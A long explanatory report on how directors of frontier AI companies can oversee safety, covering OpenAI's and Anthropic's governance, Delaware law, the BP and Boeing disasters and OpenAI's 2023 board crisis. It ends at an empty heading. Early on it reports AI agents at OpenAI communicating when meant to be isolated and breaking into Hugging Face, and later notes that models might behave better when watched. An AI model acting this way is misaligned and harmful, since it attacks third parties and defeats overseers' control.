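# What directors need to know to challenge a frontier AI company's management on safety

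## What does the board of a frontier AI company decide, and who informs it?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a board of directors, a small group with final legal responsibility for what the company does, and a management team of executives who run it from day to day. Some people belong to both, such as Dario Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive and a director. Directors who hold no executive post are called outside directors, or non-executive directors in British sources, and the job of checking what executives report about safety falls mostly to them.

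### Directors and management

Delaware law governs the boards of both companies. Under Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's board either manages its business or directs others who do. At a company with thousands of employees, a part-time board can only direct. According to the State of Delaware's guide to corporate law, the board sets and oversees long-term plans and strategy, and hires and fires the executives. It can also delegate some of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The strongest of these powers is firing the chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later.

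Outside directors do not train or test models. They learn that a model is safe enough to sell from a document written by someone who works for the chief executive, so the people they oversee produce most of the evidence about themselves.

This can happen without dishonesty, because management sometimes does not understand its own situation, as at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has reconstructed the events. In May a team noticed that AI agents, models working through tasks on their own, were communicating through an improvised message board when they should have been isolated from one another, but the team did not understand what this meant. On June 27 staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for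 sharing AI models, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Nobody outside the company knows whether the board committee responsible for safety had heard about the earlier episodes. If it had, it would presumably also have heard the staff's conclusion that the test could go on. A director who had no way to check that conclusion would have been no better placed than the staff to make that judgment.

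### The documents behind a safety claim

Most of what directors discuss about safety refers to a safety framework, a developer's published rules for which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, it commits OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches "critical" ability in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research.

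A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. People have to judge whether a model has reached that level, and at OpenAI those people are employees.

They judge from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice network inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and count how often it succeeds. When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, a document reporting the tests and the risks. The company writes the system card and its own framework, and usually designs the evaluations too. A director should see the results before the public does, and in more detail, but they still come from the company.

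### One release at OpenAI

When OpenAI wants to sell access to a new model, employees evaluate it and compare the results with the thresholds. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. None of these steps requires an outside director to act.

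OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can now intervene. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may pursue a public mission alongside profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The SSC's position is unusual because it is a committee of the nonprofit's board, so its members are responsible for the mission rather than the company's earnings.

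The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) rest on the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI, signed on October 27, 2025. In it, the attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring if the company kept to certain commitments. Clause 11 lets the SSC insist on extra safeguards or stop a release altogether. It can do so even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds, so management cannot answer the committee just by showing that a model met them.

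A director who checks only whether the company followed its own framework will never find a reason to use the power in that clause. The reason has to be something like a doubt about the tests or a danger that the framework's drafters did not foresee.

Other clauses fill out the committee's position:

- The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security (clause 9).
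- On those issues the SSC and the company's own board may consider only the mission, and must leave stockholders' financial interests out of account (clause 8).
- The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings, including committee meetings. The chair receives whatever the company's board regularly receives, plus anything further that the board gets on AI safety and security (clause 10).
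- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them (clause 2).

The chair's right to information under clause 10 covers only what somebody has already shared with the company's board, so it does not entitle the chair to a troubling result that management never sends to the board. Clause 13 offers a way round this. It lets the nonprofit call on the company's staff, research and models where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two sides disagree. The nonprofit needs people with time to use that right, but the SSC's members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

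OpenAI has also not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", as the same group points out, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's consent. Independence is another concern, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition meant to ease this concern: within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

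There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. The dates and reasons are not public, so it is hard to say whether the committee caught something that management had missed or only asked for more time.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and board

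Anthropic relies more on the choice of directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to sell shares to the public, describes two special holdings of stock. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds one and uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company of the seven co-founders holds the other, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining three directors.

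Public investors share the other 49.9% of the votes, so the founders always outvote them when united. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes follow the split among public votes. The founders lose their voting share once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

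On paper, the trust has a one-seat majority on Anthropic's board, with four directors of seven, but one of those four seats is open to dispute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, when the trustees nominate one designated director, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. A Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, adds that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, so a member of management has a say in who oversees management. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The board's makeup gives this some support, because without the designated seat the trustees have only three directors of seven.

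A vacancy has a similar effect. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, which left its directors with three of the six votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force, before the share sale.

The trustees may also have more direct powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article from days before the filing, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

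Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus that a decision to release a dangerous model go to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of two outside directors. Section 141(a) also places the company under the board's direction unless its charter provides otherwise, so a majority of directors could order management to hold a model back. But outsiders cannot tell from the prospectus whether management has to ask the board first. At OpenAI the SSC has a contractual right of approval, whereas an Anthropic director may first have to find out that there is something to object to.

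### What section 141(e) protects

Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on reports from its officers, its employees and the board's own committees. The protection also covers advice from outside experts, under conditions. *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) lists three: the directors must believe that the advice falls within the expert's professional competence, somebody must have chosen the expert with reasonable care, and the reliance must be in good faith, which is the most important requirement and the trickiest.

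Section 141(e) is a sensible rule, because few people would join a board if every mistaken report could cost them their savings, and no director could personally check everything a large company does. But it protects directors only from liability, not from bad advice. For example, the head of safety might report that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, and it might later turn out that the testers had not brought out the model's full ability. A director who read the report, trusted its author and voted in good faith to release the model would have the law's protection, but the model would be just as dangerous.

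Directors may also rely on a committee's report, so a whole board can lawfully base its view of a model on the two or three members who examined it, or on the one who understood the subject.

Even to qualify for protection, a director must reasonably believe that a question lies within an adviser's competence, and that takes a rough understanding of the fields involved. An engineer who is very good at securing networks, for example, may have little idea what a foreign intelligence service would spend to get into one. The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI requires directors who serve on both boards to receive annual training on their fiduciary duties from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers, but it doesn't require anyone to learn about AI.

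### Five competencies, and the behaviour of challenge

A board needs knowledge in five areas to judge such advice. The first is machine learning, where directors need to understand how developers train models, and why training produces the behaviour it does, well enough to follow two researchers who disagree. The second is evaluation and interpretability, which means knowing what a test result establishes about a model and how far to trust research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A director can know a lot about building models and still misread test results, much as a good chemist may misjudge a drug trial.

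Security competence means knowing how to protect the company's systems, above all its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. After the Hugging Face break-in, security competence also has to include knowing how to keep the company's own models inside their test environments. National-security competence means knowing which governments might steal a model or put it to hostile use, what their agencies can do, and what the company's own government may ask of it.

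Catastrophic-risk judgment is the ability to decide sensibly about unlikely, enormous and irreversible harms with no past cases to count. It is less a body of knowledge than the other four are, and probably harder to recognise in a board candidate.

Constructive challenge differs from competence because it is something directors do. They question management's assumptions and evidence until the answer is adequate, without taking over management's job. A professor of machine learning who sits silently through meetings is competent but does not challenge management. A retired banker may challenge management by repeatedly asking how the testers know what they claim to know, yet be unable to tell whether the answer is sound or merely fluent.

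Kolter's testimony includes an example of the two working together. Besides the two formal requests for delay, Kolter recalled many occasions when the SSC asked for information or more data before its final review, and these requests also delayed the model. A committee member had to notice what was missing and say so, but the committee did not have to order a halt.

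## What did BP's and Boeing's disasters show about directors' safety expertise?

Frontier AI companies have had boards for only a few years, so the fullest evidence about directors who failed to prevent a disaster comes from older industries. The oil company BP had a refinery explosion in 2005 and a well blowout in 2010, and the aircraft maker Boeing had two fatal 737 MAX crashes within five months. Critics of both companies asked for directors with more safety expertise, and both companies eventually recruited some.

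Adding a safety expert to the board suits only one kind of failure, where directors do not know enough to recognise a danger. Directors who could recognise it may have no channel through which to hear about it, or they may know about it and lack the will to act. A new expert does little to fix either of those problems.

### Texas City and the injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

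BP had been getting safer by the measure most companies used, the number of recordable injuries for every 200,000 hours worked. This injury rate tracks personal safety, which means protecting individual workers from falls, burns, dropped tools and the like. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment so that they do not explode, burn or poison people, and it takes different work. A manager could postpone repairs to a tower's level alarm for years without adding one injury to the count, because a broken alarm hurts nobody until the tower overflows. A big refinery also has enough minor injuries each year to make the injury rate informative, but it may go decades between explosions, so a year without one is very weak evidence that the next will be safe.

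BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry into its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former secretary of state James Baker. Its eleven members included Nancy Leveson, an expert on the safety of complex engineered systems, and Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors. The panel concluded, in a statement carried by CBS News, that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

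BP's directors had been monitoring process safety from information that management presented to them, and the panel found a "substantial gulf" between how the refineries' safety systems performed and how the company thought they performed. The panel criticized the directors for never making sure that management put a comprehensive process safety system in place, though it did not accuse them of breaking the law. One of its ten recommendations was for an independent monitor to report to the board for five years.

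So the Baker Panel mostly found a problem with how information reached the board. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, put more weight on expertise. Its March 2007 report noted that none of BP's independent directors had a background in refinery operations and process safety, which meant that none could tell whether management was giving the board everything it needed. The agency asked BP to appoint a director with that background. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the agency, seems to have been less certain about the cause. In a speech reported by the Claims Journal (2007), she described two very different possible failings, saying that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information.

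BP accepted the proposal for a monitor but not the one for a director. It hired L. Duane Wilson, a member of the Baker Panel, to advise the board for five years. It also created a senior executive committee on operational risk and widened the remit of the board's safety committee, which began receiving a quarterly compilation of process safety indicators known as the Orange Book.

### The Deepwater Horizon

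Five years after Texas City, on April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from the contractor Transocean. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

BP already had a board safety committee, the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, when the Macondo well blew out. Its chairman, William Castell, had run a medical technology business, and another member, Cynthia Carroll, ran the mining company Anglo American. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the board still had no independent director with the background in refining and process safety that the agency had asked for in 2007, and no independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. Other directors had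 plenty of oil expertise, including the chief executive, Tony Hayward, a geologist who had spent his career at BP, but he was one of the people the committee was supposed to oversee.

The figures BP published shortly before the blowout looked good. Its injury rate had fallen from 0.48 in 2007 to 0.34 in 2009, and Hayward told shareholders that major incidents in the refining division were down 90% since 2005. The annual report gave only three numbers that BP described as safety indicators, and they covered injuries, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists some that would have revealed more about the risk of a blowout:

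- how often oil or gas pushed its way into a well unexpectedly, which drillers call a kick
- how quickly crews responded to kicks
- how many inspections and audits were overdue
- how often tests found a fault in a safety barrier

The Orange Book gave directors more information than shareholders had, but the agency judged the book's indicators to be limited too. The agency argued that a committee without a specialist might depend on an employee to point out gaps in the information that employees had sent it. The board could consult Wilson, but Wilson's post resulted from an inquiry into refineries, and Wilson was an adviser without a vote.

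Confusion between personal and process safety can persist even after a disaster, as it did at Transocean. In 2009, safety counted for 20% of the company's bonus formula and financial results for 70%, and the safety portion mainly tracked injuries and dropped objects. After the blowout, Transocean awarded bonuses for what was, by its own formula, its best year ever in safety, and the chief executive had to apologise. The board's health, safety and environment committee met once in 2010, while its audit committee met 17 times.

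There are few official findings about BP's directors. In January 2011, President Obama's commission on the spill blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and the cementing contractor Halliburton, but said little about boards. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* criticised the commission for ignoring the role of BP's directors and senior leaders. The main official source for the view that BP's board lacked the right knowledge is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which in 2016 was partly defending its own 2007 advice. The agency was also fairly cautious. It raised as a "legitimate question" whether a director with offshore experience could have improved the board's oversight, but did not say that such a director would have prevented the blowout.

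If BP had done exactly what the agency asked in 2007, it would have appointed a refinery specialist, but the next disaster happened on a drilling rig, which complicates the agency's argument. By 2016 the agency was pointing to a second missing specialism, offshore drilling.

A refinery specialist might still have helped, because the basic method of process safety also works on a well. The method is to list the barriers that stand between normal operation and an explosion, then ask for evidence that each one works. Some BP staff knew this. In May 2008, a presentation to the company's drilling leaders in the Gulf proposed diagramming each major hazard and its barriers, and agreeing with contractors who was responsible for each barrier. The agency found little evidence that BP followed this up with contractors, and no document showing that anyone used such diagrams at Macondo. A director who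 knew to ask for the Macondo diagram might have discovered that there wasn't one.

Bowman, the admiral from the Baker Panel, joined BP's board in late 2010. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed its old recommendation as met by acceptable alternative means, partly because BP had added several directors with expertise relevant to process safety (*Status Change Summary*, 2016).

### Who sat on Boeing's board

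A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Five days after the second crash, the company sent out Boeing's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019), which sets out the directors' careers. The thirteen people on the board when the aircraft crashed were:

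| Background | Directors |
|---|---|
| Aviation | Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive; David Calhoun, whose businesses at General Electric had included aircraft engines; Lawrence Kellner, former head of Continental Airlines |
| Military and government | Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral; Kenneth Duberstein, former White House chief of staff; Caroline Kennedy, former ambassador to Japan; Susan Schwab, former US trade representative |
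| Health care and insurance | Robert Bradway of Amgen; Arthur Collins, formerly of Medtronic; Ronald Williams, formerly of Aetna; Edward Liddy, formerly of Allstate |
| Energy and telecoms | Lynn Good of Duke Energy; Mike Zafirovski, formerly of Nortel |

Boeing's board was made up of eminent generalists, but it had some knowledge of aviation. Boeing credited four of its thirteen nominees that spring with in-depth aerospace expertise. Calhoun became lead director, the outside directors' senior member, in April 2018, according to Boeing (2018). So for six months before the first crash, the person best placed to challenge the chief executive had once run an aircraft-engine business.

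Boeing said it wanted directors with experience in areas such as marketing and public policy, but did not mention safety. Its board had committees for audit, finance, pay, nominations and classified programmes, but none for aircraft safety.

### What the Delaware court found

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Shareholders usually try to show this by arguing either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Few such claims get past the first stage, but on September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let this one go ahead on both grounds. Zurn had to assume at that stage that the shareholders' allegations were true, but they had drawn many of them from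 Boeing's own board papers.

As Zurn described it, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but did not take up safety specifically. The full board did not discuss safety regularly and management had no duty to raise it, so directors heard about it irregularly, and what they heard was mostly favourable. One ground concerned this lack of a reliable way to get safety information, and the other concerned whether directors acted on warnings. After the Lion Air crash, they could no longer claim that nobody had told them, but by the shareholders' account they treated it as a publicity and litigation problem and did not ask whether the aircraft was safe. Zurn's reasoning did not depend on whether any director understood flight controls.

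Boeing's own changes support the view that the channel was the larger problem. In August 2019, the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing (2019) said it chose the members for their long experience leading organisations "where safety is paramount". The chairman, Giambastiani, had spent his career on nuclear submarines, and the other two members were Good and Kellner. All three had been directors during both crashes and had served on the audit committee, which dealt with risk. The board therefore already included the people Boeing considered best qualified to oversee safety, but nobody had assigned them to do it.

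The board also recommended creating a safety organisation inside the company that would report to both senior management and the committee. It proposed that engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units, and that the chief engineer receive every safety report.

### Adding experts, and the door plug

Boeing also looked for new expertise. Its *Corporate Governance Principles* (2019), revised that August, added safety to the list of experience the board considers in candidates. In October Boeing elected John Richardson, a retired admiral who had been head of the US Navy, and put him on the safety committee. The following year it nominated Steven Mollenkopf, an engineer who ran the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Akhil Johri, a former finance chief of the aerospace supplier United Technologies. Boeing's *Withdrawal of Nominee for Election as Director* cites all three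 as adding to the board's "safety, engineering, and aerospace expertise", though that description fits Johri less well because his role had been in finance.

The shareholders' case was settled in November 2021. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million on the directors' behalf, and HeraldNet's *Insurers for several current and former Boeing board members will pay millions* reports that no director had to pay anything. Boeing agreed to appoint another director with relevant experience within a year and to have at least three such directors in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. It also agreed to require an independent chairman, separate from the chief executive, and to hire an ombudsman for employees who feared retaliation for raising safety issues.

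The settlement defined relevant experience loosely. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, written by the shareholders' own lawyers, describes it as experience in aviation, engineering or product-safety oversight, any one of which was enough. Under that wording, the board that presided over the crashes might well have passed, with Muilenburg, Calhoun and Kellner as the three qualifying directors. The ombudsman is probably the more useful settlement term, because it gives employees another way to report bad news upward.

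By January 2024 Boeing had a far better qualified board, and its safety committee was more than four years old. Besides Richardson, the board included David Joyce, who had run General Electric's aviation business, and Stayce Harris, a retired air force general and former airline pilot. On January 5, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had taken the plug out for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. In June 2025 it attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

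After the crashes, Congress ordered the aviation regulator to convene a group of experts. The group did most of its work before the door-plug accident and reported seven weeks after it. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the organisation on safety culture, and doubted that employees felt able to report problems without retaliation. The Baker Panel had made similar findings at BP seventeen years earlier. Boeing, however, already had expert directors and a safety committee during the period the group described.

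Boeing's directors were far removed from the work that left four bolts missing, and a single accident cannot show that the committee was useless, because it may have prevented others. Boeing has kept recruiting directors with safety expertise. The newest, Brad Tilden, is a former head of the group that owns Alaska Airlines. Boeing counts him as its tenth new independent director since 2019.

### How far expertise explains the failures

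The case for expertise is strongest at BP before Texas City. The directors were looking at numbers that could not reveal the risk of an explosion, and none of the independent directors had the training to notice. The case is weaker for 2010, because the Baker Panel's report had by then explained that injury rates were no guide to process safety. Any director who had read it could have asked for other measures, even without refinery experience. Knowing which measures to ask for did take some expertise, and a specialist would probably have been most useful for that.

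Hindsight makes the case for directors' safety expertise look stronger than it is. A dozen directors cannot cover every specialism in a large company, so after any disaster an investigator will find one that the board lacked. Neither the Baker Panel nor the U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared BP's directors with those of oil companies that had avoided a catastrophe. If those boards had just as few drillers and process engineers, the shortage does not explain much about why BP had disasters and the other companies did not.

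The one further case that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites is also a disaster. Methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand in November 2010, and none of the company's six directors had experience of underground coal mining. But the details suggest causes other than this inexperience at least as strongly. One of the two members of the board's health and safety committee was a mechanical engineer by training, but the committee had not met for 13 months. The board also did not know the results of an insurance survey that had warned of a methane explosion. A coal expert might have insisted that the committee meet, but it is hard to see what else one could have done while it wasn't meeting.

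BP's Texas City refinery suggests that directors need the will to act as well as expertise. Federal inspectors counted 439 wilful safety violations there in 2009, four years after the explosion, and in August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for failing to fix problems at the site. Every director must have known that the refinery was dangerous. They may not have known which repairs were outstanding, but they had every reason to find out. David Walker's 2009 review of British banks also blamed directors' behaviour more than the way banks had organised their boards.

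BP, like Boeing, had another accident after its experts arrived. In September 2022, flammable liquid escaped at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and caught fire, killing two workers. The accident was much smaller than the one at Texas City, but it was the same general kind of process safety failure.

BP and Boeing seem to have needed different things. Boeing's board had people who understood aviation and safety, but it had no routine for reviewing safety. BP's board had a safety committee and a quarterly book of indicators, but the indicators left out much of what mattered. Expertise helps most in a situation like BP's, because somebody has to decide what information the committee should receive. It does not make a committee meet or make executives pass on bad news, and an outvoted expert cannot make the other directors act on that news.

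### What carries over to AI

AI companies could easily repeat the injury-rate mistake. A developer can count how often its model gives ordinary users a harmful answer and reduce that number from one release to the next. This is worth doing, but it is the equivalent of improving personal safety. Directors can learn almost nothing from that number about whether the model could break out of a test environment or help somebody make a weapon, and the tests for those dangers can also be falsely reassuring.

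OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's safety and risk committee give safety a dedicated place on the board, which it did not have at Boeing in 2018. BP's example suggests that this is little reassurance by itself. A director on either committee would do better to ask what information the committee receives, how often, who chose it, and whether staff who find problems can reach the committee without going through the chief executive.

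The expertise itself carries over less well to frontier AI. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP for a director who knew process safety, people in the industry understood what that meant, because engineers had spent decades developing the discipline. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team goes through a plant section by section, asking what would happen if the flow stopped, reversed or ran too hot. US regulations had required this or a similar analysis since 1992. Past accidents and maintenance records also gave engineers a rough idea of how often valves and alarms fail. BP could find someone who had spent a career doing this work and could measure its refineries against an accepted standard.

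Frontier AI has nothing so settled. Researchers have not agreed on which barriers stand between a powerful model and a catastrophe, and they have no long record of how often each one fails. Nobody has thirty years' experience with these systems. Unlike a valve, a model might also behave better because an inspector is watching.

A technical director at an AI company can therefore offer the board less certainty than a process safety engineer could have offered BP's. But directors without technical knowledge lose even more, because they have no standard indicators to rely on and can't hire a firm to check the company against an established code. If BP's directors had asked whether a well's barriers worked, someone could have told them, whereas an AI company's directors may ask an equally good question, learn that nobody knows the answer, and still have to decide whether to release the model.

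## Was a lack of expertise to blame in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Unlike the boards of BP and Boeing, which failed to act on a danger in time, OpenAI's board did act, using the strongest power it had. Some critics say the directors had too little boardroom experience, and others say too few of them understood the technology. The directors' defenders say they knew enough but lacked information and real power.

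### Four votes out of six

Three of the board's six members that autumn were executives: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, was a software engineer who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the world's best-known machine-learning researchers, partly because of AlexNet, an image-recognition system he built with two colleagues in 2012.

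The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy and security at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had worked in robotics.

Sutskever knew much more than these three about what went on inside the company. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record posted on LessWrong, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority. He testified on October 1, 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so it did not settle whose account of 2023 was right.

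When Sutskever took his concerns to the outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He and the three outside directors then voted to dismiss Altman and to remove both Altman and Brockman from the board. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

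Brockman quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, moved to hire him and Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. Sutskever also signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He said he was trying to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she soon began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

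On November 21 the directors gave in. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

### Were the directors too inexperienced?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the dismissal was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned". He complained that nobody on the board had contacted him beforehand and that he could not get clear reasons afterwards (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake, but its money gave it no formal say over the nonprofit's board, so the directors did not need his consent (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

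Sutskever's criticism is harder to discount, because he voted to fire Altman. Under oath, he called the process "rushed" and said this was "because the board was inexperienced". When a lawyer for OpenAI asked what the board was inexperienced in, he answered, "In board matters." OpenAI had reason to make the old board look bad, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying for his lawyers.

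The details Sutskever gave are better evidence than his overall verdict. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Some of what she told him was second-hand, and he said it did not occur to him to check it with the people involved. In the memo he suggested employees the directors might interview, but he could not say whether anyone had followed up. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

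The law firm WilmerHale reached a similar view of the process. After Altman's return, a committee led by Taylor and Summers hired the firm to review what had happened, and its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, the directors had acted within their powers, but quickly, without a full inquiry, and without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond. The summary also said that they had not expected to destabilise the company. Sutskever said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

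The directors did have reasons to hurry. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of lying to other directors that autumn to get her off the board. The directors who voted to remove Altman also held only four of the six votes. If one of them had changed sides during a long inquiry, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed.

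That may justify secrecy before the vote, but it does much less to justify how little the directors explained afterwards. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors had chosen her to run the company, apparently without making sure that she would stand by their decision.

The directors also struggled to persuade anyone else. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit's director could hold that view in principle, since the mission was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but it was a poor way to calm people who were about to resign. According to Fortune (2023), Toner herself told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was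 meant to strengthen OpenAI.

By Sutskever's account, the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival, that weekend and letting its leaders take over. He opposed the idea, and it came to nothing within days. The board probably did not have much of a plan if it was considering this a day or two after firing its chief executive.

"Inexperienced" fits some of the four directors better than others. D'Angelo had run Quora for more than a decade. But few people ever remove a popular chief executive, and running a company gives little practice in doing so.

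### Could too few of them judge the technology?

A lack of expertise was probably not the main problem on OpenAI's board. Few company boards have had a member who knew as much about the product as Sutskever did. Brockman and D'Angelo also had long careers in software, and Toner studied AI professionally.

The critique is stronger when limited to outside directors. None of the three was a machine-learning researcher, so the board members with the deepest technical knowledge worked for or with Sam Altman, the CEO they were supposed to oversee. Sutskever testified that he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he raised his concerns. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had by then spent about a year collecting evidence. For most of that time, the outside directors got little benefit from having him on the board.

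Even so, the dispute that led to Altman's dismissal was about whether he told the truth, and technical knowledge was of limited use in settling it. One section of Sutskever's memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought on this question. Murati later gave what appears to be the same account under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review.

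Sutskever had not asked Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, Sutskever said he didn't know. The lawyer then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, and Sutskever said he had thought he knew in 2023, but only secondhand. He could probably have explained the model better than almost anyone, but he only needed to make a phone call to find out whether it had passed a safety review.

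### What the board was not told

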